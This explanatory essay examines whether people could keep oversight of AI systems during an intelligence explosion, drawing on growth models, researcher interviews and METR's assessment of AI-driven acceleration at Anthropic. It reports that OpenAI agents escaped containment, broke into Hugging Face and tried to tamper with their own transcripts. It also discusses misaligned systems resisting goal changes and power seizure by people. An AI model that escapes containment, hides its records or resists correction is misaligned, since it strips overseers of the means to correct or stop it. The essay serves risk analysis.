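# Loss of human control during a fast AI capability transition: what an intelligence explosion would mean for oversight

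## The intelligence explosion argument and what it says about control

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which years of advances arrive within months or less. It happens through recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, however much or little humans are involved. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether such an acceleration is possible. A separate question is whether people could still understand, check and correct AI systems during one.

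An intelligence explosion could make oversight harder partly because new AI systems would arrive faster than staff could test them. Suppose a company needs three months to probe a new system for dangerous abilities, read samples of its work and trace odd behaviour back to its training. If a successor takes a year to build, the tests finish well before it is ready. If AI systems do most of the research and a successor takes six weeks, the company has built two more generations by the time the results are in. If the tests find a fault, the faulty system may already have written code and chosen training data for both. The staff still have the authority to stop the work, but they learn too late that they should have used it.

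### Good's argument and its condition

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

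Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

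In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that writers who quote the passage often cut that last clause. To meet its condition, the machine must be willing to explain how to control it, and people must be able to tell whether the explanation is right. Good took neither for granted. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles. His paper nonetheless opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found that Good had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

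For decades the intelligence explosion was speculation, and many scientists thought poorly of it. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden (2023) records that the astronomer Martin Rees placed later enthusiasts of the idea at or beyond the "visionary fringe", and calls his scepticism reasonable given how little formal theory or observation supported the claims. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how the idea has since gone, within a few years, from an old theoretical possibility to something that companies are pursuing, including a startup named Recursive.

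### The argument in steps

The best-known recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026). Published in September, the paper has 22 authors, including the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It argues that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion could happen once AI systems take over AI research, and that the stakes, including loss of human control, justify urgent preparation despite considerable uncertainty.

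This version starts from less than Good's did. Good began with a machine already better than people at everything, so he had no need to explain how skill in designing machines turns into skill at anything else. The current argument begins with systems that are good at AI research in particular, and has to make up the difference. Set out in full, the case for worrying about control runs as follows:

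1. AI research becomes automated: AI systems come to do most or all of it without a person doing the work.
2. That automation speeds up AI progress sharply.
3. The resulting ability spreads beyond AI research to most other intellectual work.
4. People's capacity to check and correct AI systems does not speed up as much.
5. Some of the systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.
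6. People may therefore lose control of them.

The first five are premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. AI systems might do the routine part of research but still need people for the ideas. Progress would not accelerate for long if research got harder faster than the automated researchers got better, or if it ran short of computing hardware. Chan and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that systems might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking well before they are good at running companies or persuading officials.

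The fourth premise compares how much AI would speed up capability research with how much it would speed up safety research and the routine checking of AI output. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research makes them reliably do what people intend. If AI sped up all three equally, people could keep pace with very fast progress, but if it sped up safety research and checking much less, they would fall behind even during a moderate acceleration.

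The theoretical case for misalignment is older than today's systems and rests mostly on two ideas, which Burden recounts. The first is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the conjecture that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent system need not have kinder aims. The second, which Stephen Omohundro proposed and Bostrom developed, is that a wide range of goals give a system the same intermediate reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goal. Both ideas describe what could happen with a system that pursues goals rationally, but they don't give a probability that a particular company's training will produce such a system, which is why the premise is worded with "may".

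An argument with many plausible steps is weaker than it feels. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. The premises are not fully independent, since a system that could do all of AI research could probably do many other things too. This estimate also covers only loss of control through an intelligence explosion. People could lose control without one by handing over decisions to AI systems at an ordinary pace, and speed would make that worse without being the cause.

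The later sections test the premises one at a time.

### Oversight as a loop with four steps

Oversight here means people's ability to observe what AI systems do, understand it, decide on it and correct it in time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained why timing matters in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), writing about the machines of his day. He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but a machine that works faster than its operators may finish its task long before they understand how it did so, and their criticism then comes too late to matter. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operators.

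One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. With a few invented details the example shows how each step can be the slow one:

- *Observe.* The warehouse reports its stock once a quarter, so for three months the owner does not see the pile growing.
- *Understand.* The figures arrive daily, but he takes a lost market for a seasonal dip.
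- *Decide.* He knows that the market has gone, but his partners meet every second month and want to discuss it first.
- *Correct.* The partners vote to stop, and the furnaces and supply contracts run on for weeks.

An owner who speeds up three of the steps and neglects the fourth can still go bankrupt. The damage also depends on how fast the factory runs. If it makes bottles ten times as fast, it makes ten times as many during the same delays. The same is true of AI progress. If AI advanced at ten times its former pace and a safety review still took six months, the field would make as much progress during each review as it used to make in five years.

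Wiener compared the operator's position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a working off switch is of little use to people who do not know when to press it.

More time would not fix every failure of the loop. Conitzer distinguishes three outcomes if the process takes off. In the mildest, AI systems are much stronger versions of today's and act mainly through computers. In the second, they also run factories and robots, but still reason in terms that people can follow. In the third, they think in concepts that people do not have, and even a system that sincerely wanted human feedback could not get useful feedback. A slower pace would help with the first two but do little for the third, because the understanding step would fail however long people had. Conitzer does not know how anyone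 would establish which of the three to expect, and says the process might equally stall and leave AI only somewhat better than before.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. Reviewers may understand everything they read but be unable to read most of the output.

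### Sudden loss, gradual surrender and seizure by people

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against their overseers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chan and colleagues cite the episode as an example of systems bypassing containment, and note that the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The agents acted outside their intended scope, but people found out and intervened, so this was a failure of oversight rather than loss of control. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks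 that are hard to shut down.

That would be a sudden loss of control, but control can also be lost gradually. Conitzer asks what it means for people to remain involved if their role is to approve steps that an AI system proposes. He compares them with a judge who must decide on bail and sees a software label that reads "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar kind of case, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman system that recommends a still more capable successor. They would still give formal approval, but the system would in effect make the decision.

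There is steady pressure to transfer work from people to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls the transfer complete once AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions without human involvement. It also explains why each partial step strengthens the incentive for the next. Suppose the machines' share of a research project takes eight days and the people's share takes two. If AI cuts the eight days to almost nothing, the project takes about two days, and people account for nearly all of the delay. Removing them then speeds up the project more than any earlier step did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a report from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input.

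Delegation of this kind is closer to ordinary dependence on experts than to loss of control, as long as the systems do what people intend and people can take the decisions back. It becomes loss of control when something goes wrong and nobody still has the knowledge or the practical means to reverse it. An organisation may pass that point without noticing, because nothing alerts it when a reviewer stops reading closely.

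Chan and colleagues list people using AI to seize power as a separate danger from loss of control. Existing checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everybody else, and an intelligence explosion could give one group that advantage. The AI systems in such a case might be perfectly obedient. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be humanity, a single person or an institution, so a system can be aligned with a would-be dictator. Restricting the strongest systems to a few trusted people makes the systems easier to contain, but it increases the risk of a power grab because those people become harder to check.

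### Who takes the argument seriously

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the premise that AI systems could recursively improve themselves.

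The figure of 20 may include people who ranked automated research near the top without having loss of control in mind, because in 18 of the transcripts the speaker treats it as something that amplifies every other risk from AI. The concern closest to the fourth premise, that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it, appears in 17 transcripts. Concern about the concentration of power appears in six. In 16, the speaker doubts on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. Many of these researchers evidently thought an explosion was worth worrying about even though they weren't convinced that one was coming.

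The sample has limits that Field and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Seven participants came from literature searches on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten came from the authors' professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations, though the authors did ask for people who would disagree. Only one author coded the themes, and Claude, an AI system, sorted participants into the categories used in the charts, including the chart of how seriously each took this risk. The study is good evidence of how informed people reason about the subject but poor evidence of what share of AI researchers agree. It is also a year old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

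The study does clearly show a split between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and said that colleagues discussed the prospect openly, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants said that company staff see progress first-hand, but also that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. They said that academics remember decades of broken promises, and one added that raising the topic at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

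A workshop in July 2025 brought the two camps together. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that participants broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now, but disagreed widely about how likely they are. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works and can each interpret the same results as consistent with their own view.

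## The feedback loop and how fast it could run

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. One trip round this loop has four stages:

1. AI systems think up changes to the way AI is built, write the code and run experiments to find out which changes work.
2. The company builds the successful changes into a new system or an update of the current one.
3. It puts the result to work on research. If the new system needs less computing to run, the same chips can run more copies of it. If it is more capable, each copy gets more done.
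4. The larger or better workforce begins the next round.

Other technologies have such loops too. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may do more of the work of producing its next generation than other technologies do. They focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress comes only from better algorithms, data and code while the amount of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. A software improvement can be used in further research almost at once, whereas new chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

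The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this figure could be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need about as much computing power as today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity, including what now serves customers.

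### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing yields, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the amount of research labour. The outcome depends on the other two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers are worth. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the gain is smaller, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.
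- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can go on improving it.

Once AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour depends on the software. If a system needs half as much computing, the company can run twice as many copies, so E grows in step with A. Putting A in place of E gives

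dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant that sets the starting speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore changes the growth rate in two ways: the larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady percentage rate. Below 1 it fades, even though AI systems do all the work.

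For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements double the efficiency of training. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

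4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. Nine doublings would have taken about 40 months at the original pace, so progress over the 17 months averages less than two and a half times its original speed.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8. By the same equation, each doubling now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so the next one takes about 15 percent longer. The table compares the two cases, both with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

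| Doublings of A | A compared with the start | r = 1.39: length of latest doubling | r = 1.39: total time | r = 0.8: length of latest doubling | r = 0.8: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 5.9 months | 15.6 months |
| 6 | 64 times | 1.1 months | 15.1 months | 9.0 months | 39 months |
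| 9 | 512 times | 0.5 months | 17 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. All but the first nine would happen in the last two months, and software quality would be infinite by month 19. That is impossible, so the model must break down before then. Chan and colleagues make the same point, noting that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

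The 17-month estimate also depends on a λ of 1.40, which is doubtful. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

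### How large r might be

Estimates of r come from the history of AI research. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares how fast software improved in three branches of the field with how fast the number of published papers grew, using papers as a stand-in for researchers. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, is 0.38 to 2.71. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

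Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these numbers are weak. Counting language papers leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now use. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not a yearly record. They call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. They also tried using growth rates for OpenAI's computing and staff in place of papers. With two thirds of the weight on computing, those rates give an r of about 0.96, which is just below the threshold of 1 instead of above it.

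Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on having more chips. In that case, r would be lower if hardware were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

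These studies measure how efficiently companies *train* models, but the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently companies *run* them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relied mainly on running efficiency and estimated r at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concluded more confidently in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Together, the estimates make acceleration plausible but do not establish that r is above 1.

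It is also unclear whether the model describes an explosion of intelligence. It treats better software as if it were more researchers, but a vast number of mediocre researchers might never do the work of one outstanding scientist. If intelligence matters more than numbers, the model understates what more capable systems could do. But intelligence may also grow more slowly than efficiency. Ho and Whitfill know of very little data on either point.

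### Why the time between generations matters

The model's infinite result depends on assuming continuous feedback, in which every small improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a company trains a system, uses it for a while and then replaces it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes this delay between systems in the mathematics and calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the "generation time".

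Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β. Each is above 1 exactly when the other is, and they are equal when β is 1, but they can differ otherwise. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

Ord asks when a growth curve can have a vertical asymptote, a date by which it rises past every finite level. Since each generation adds only a finite amount, infinitely many generations must fit in before that date, so the generation time must approach zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. If the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, all the generations together take four years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The size of the improvements matters much less. Adding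 the same fixed amount each time is enough to produce an asymptote if the generations shorten quickly enough, and no finite improvement is large enough if they don't.

Suppose every generation needs a training run of at least three months. There can then be at most four generations a year, and software quality never becomes infinite, but growth could still be extremely fast. If the worked example ran in three-month steps, with each gain depending on the quality of the previous system, the first new generation would be about 1.4 times as good as the starting system. The seventh would be more than twice as good as the sixth, and the tenth about five times as good as the ninth. Software quality would reach 512 times its starting level in about 30 months, rather than 17.

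Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through phases. Progress begins at the pace of human research and accelerates as automation shortens the generation time. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth may settle at a steady but much higher percentage rate. It then levels off as the software nears a ceiling, which could be the limit of what any intelligence can do or just the best that current methods and data allow. Measurements of one phase give limited evidence about the next, so a company that saw its monthly growth rise from 10 to 20 to 30 percent would know that progress was accelerating but not how far it would go.

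### Five things that could slow it down

**Diminishing returns.** Sustaining progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken more and more researchers. AI research has also used up some easy gains; Tadepalli's example is removing duplicate text from training data. Automated researchers could still multiply faster than ideas get harder to find, which is what an r above 1 means. But the equation comes from economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold. It would predict almost instant progress if researchers could be added without limit. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

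**Computing for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test ideas, and in a software-driven explosion the supply of chips barely grows. The outcome depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by switching heavily towards computing, then computing and researchers can replace each other.

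Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other, and a value of 0 means that adding more of one is useless without more of the other. Their first model gave 2.58. Their second, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An explosion remains possible under the first estimate, but under the second, the shortage of experiments prevents one unless ideas are so easy to find that human researchers alone could have set it off.

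The data are not enough to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. They warn that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Making software more efficient does not by itself solve the problem, since it reduces the computing needed for experiments and final training runs equally. Learning more from small experiments would help. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at it.

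There are also cases in between. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour can partly replace it, all their estimates of r should be cut to a third, which puts every one below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a version of the economists' argument in which thinking is only a weak substitute for experiments, and vice versa. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would rule out infinite growth, but the speed-up would still be enormous.

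**Data.** Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. People may also have little to teach systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models now generate their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research suits this method, because a system can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. The method suits biology and other fields with slow or expensive feedback less well, so a shortage of data might slow progress in those fields without stopping the feedback loop in AI research.

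**Tasks that are hard to automate.** If people still have to do some of the research, that part may limit the pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how this could turn an explosion into a temporary burst of growth. If two processes each account for half of a system's computing cost and AI can improve only one, then even making that process free cuts the total by only half. Progress then stalls until AI can also improve the other.

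Tadepalli gives conditions under which progress could keep accelerating even if AI never took over every task. The share of work left to people must shrink quickly enough, and the compute needed for each automated task must also fall quickly enough. Neither can make up for the other. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs just as much compute for each, the same chips have to cover more work. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks still left to people limit how fast progress can go.

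To see whether both conditions hold, he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The main obstacle was usually cost. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. His figures for automation are more optimistic, but he assumes that a task is hard to automate only because it takes a person a long time, so a short decision that needs excellent judgement would count as easy.

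**Slow processes.** Training runs can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how much they would slow the loop. A company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by training more efficiently. Ord observes that some loops are much quicker than others, since redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while developing a better initial training process takes months and a successor to current chip-printing technology could take decades. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early if nothing else changes, because each covers only a small part of what makes a system good at research.

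### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI would bring accelerating growth in general intelligence that continues until machines far surpass people. He thinks such a striking claim needs strong evidence, and that the best-known arguments for it, including those of the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not provide that evidence. He also doubts the claim for reasons that overlap with the frictions above: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up an otherwise fast process, and chips face physical limits.

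Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the resources put into it. For decades, computing power grew exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting improved roughly linearly. If that pattern held, even explosive growth in software efficiency might bring only modest growth in ability.

How much this proves depends on the scale used. Ord, who does not discuss Thorstad, points out that the standard chess rating is logarithmic. If a player's rating rises steadily, their odds of beating an opponent of constant strength rise exponentially, so the same record can look linear or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's example, but it doesn't help his opponents much, because they have no agreed scale for intelligence either.

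His point about the burden of proof is stronger. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and two reasonable models of the same companies lead to opposite conclusions about computing. This evidence is far too weak to show that growth would keep accelerating until AI became vastly intelligent. His point counts for less against a shorter burst in which several years of progress arrive within one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and more than ten years at about 20 percent. These are the researchers' own guesses, but even three years of progress in one would leave people little time to react.

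### Calendar time per step

Oversight depends much more on how many weeks pass between one system and the next, and how much changes in those weeks, than on whether growth is infinite. The value of r alone does not determine the interval or the amount of change, because r describes whether progress speeds up or slows down from its starting pace. The worked example starts at today's pace, but full automation might begin with a jump to a faster one, since a company could go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions.

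If automation first makes progress ten times faster in the fading case, where r is 0.8, the first doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. Each later doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, so the ninth takes about six weeks. All nine take seven and a half months, less than half as long as in the accelerating case that starts at today's pace. Human overseers would have less time for each of the first six doublings than in the accelerating case, and more for each of the last three. They would have to keep up with very fast change even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord makes the same point about a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration, which would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

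A long generation time would give people more time to examine each system, but the changes between systems could still be large. In the stepwise version of the worked example, with training runs fixed at three months, reviewers would always have three months per generation, even as the gap between one system and its successor grew from 1.4 times to five times. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrive. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training in which models learn from answers that a computer can check.

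## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

The models of the feedback loop mostly describe what happens once AI systems do all the research. In late 2026, people still direct the work and AI systems help them. The most detailed evidence on how much that help has sped up research is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

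### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal records, including staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models, computing power used for training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. They did not try the unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR neither asked for that access nor received it.

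The doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success and a program or a language model can grade the answer. The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the team agreed on about 2.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them. On its own, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though they described early signs that it might soon. So the pace of research may have doubled while people still ran it.

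### From test scores to an acceleration factor

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio of the current rate of progress to an earlier rate is called an acceleration factor. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. Anthropic's models improved as much on the index in the past year as in the two years before it.

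The factor is calculated by dividing by the earlier rate, so errors in that rate can change the result a lot. If the earlier models had improved by 13 points a year, the same 19 points would give a factor of about 1.5. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger.

The index's scale is also uncertain, because task difficulty has no natural unit and has to be inferred. Suppose 40 tasks are ranked by difficulty. One model solves the first 10, its successor a year later solves the first 20, and the next a year after that solves all 40. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the second year brought twice as much progress as the first, a factor of 2. If the tasks after the twentieth are half as far apart as the earlier ones, the factor is 1. If they are 1.5 times as far apart, the factor is 3.

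METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied assumptions of this kind. Brinsa adds that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing among them, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
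| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case including those companies could distort the comparison. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

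Including unreleased models raises the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three of these finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders who follow only public releases may therefore be several models behind. The generation time can't be calculated from these dates alone, because that would require knowing when each run began and whether one model helped build the next.

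### What AI contributed

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the pace actually rose to only 1.4 times its old level and AI's share was the same, AI added only about a third of a year's extra progress per year.

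The 80 percent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that, with AI, people now try many more of the experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to program.

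Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered them with little effort, and because someone who finishes a program in an hour may still wait a week for the experiment that uses it. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence, partly because earlier studies had shown that people judge such gains badly.

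Counts of computer code don't rely on self-reports, but they are hard to convert into research output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output has at least doubled. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work. Even instant coding would then let them finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that they are using code in place of some other work, for instance by trying an idea out instead of debating it.

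That inference assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A commenter on Kwa's post offers another explanation, that teams now test many more ideas without finding good ones much more often. In that case, the amount of code would grow faster than the number of discoveries.

METR's finding about training compute also does not rule out that the acceleration depends on spending more on computing for other uses, such as running AI agents and experiments. If each gain in pace requires a large rise in that spending, AI is speeding up research only as long as the company can buy or free up more computing. METR saw figures on agent spending, but the public cannot use them to work out how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from such spending.

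### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Bot Mutiny names three kinds: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

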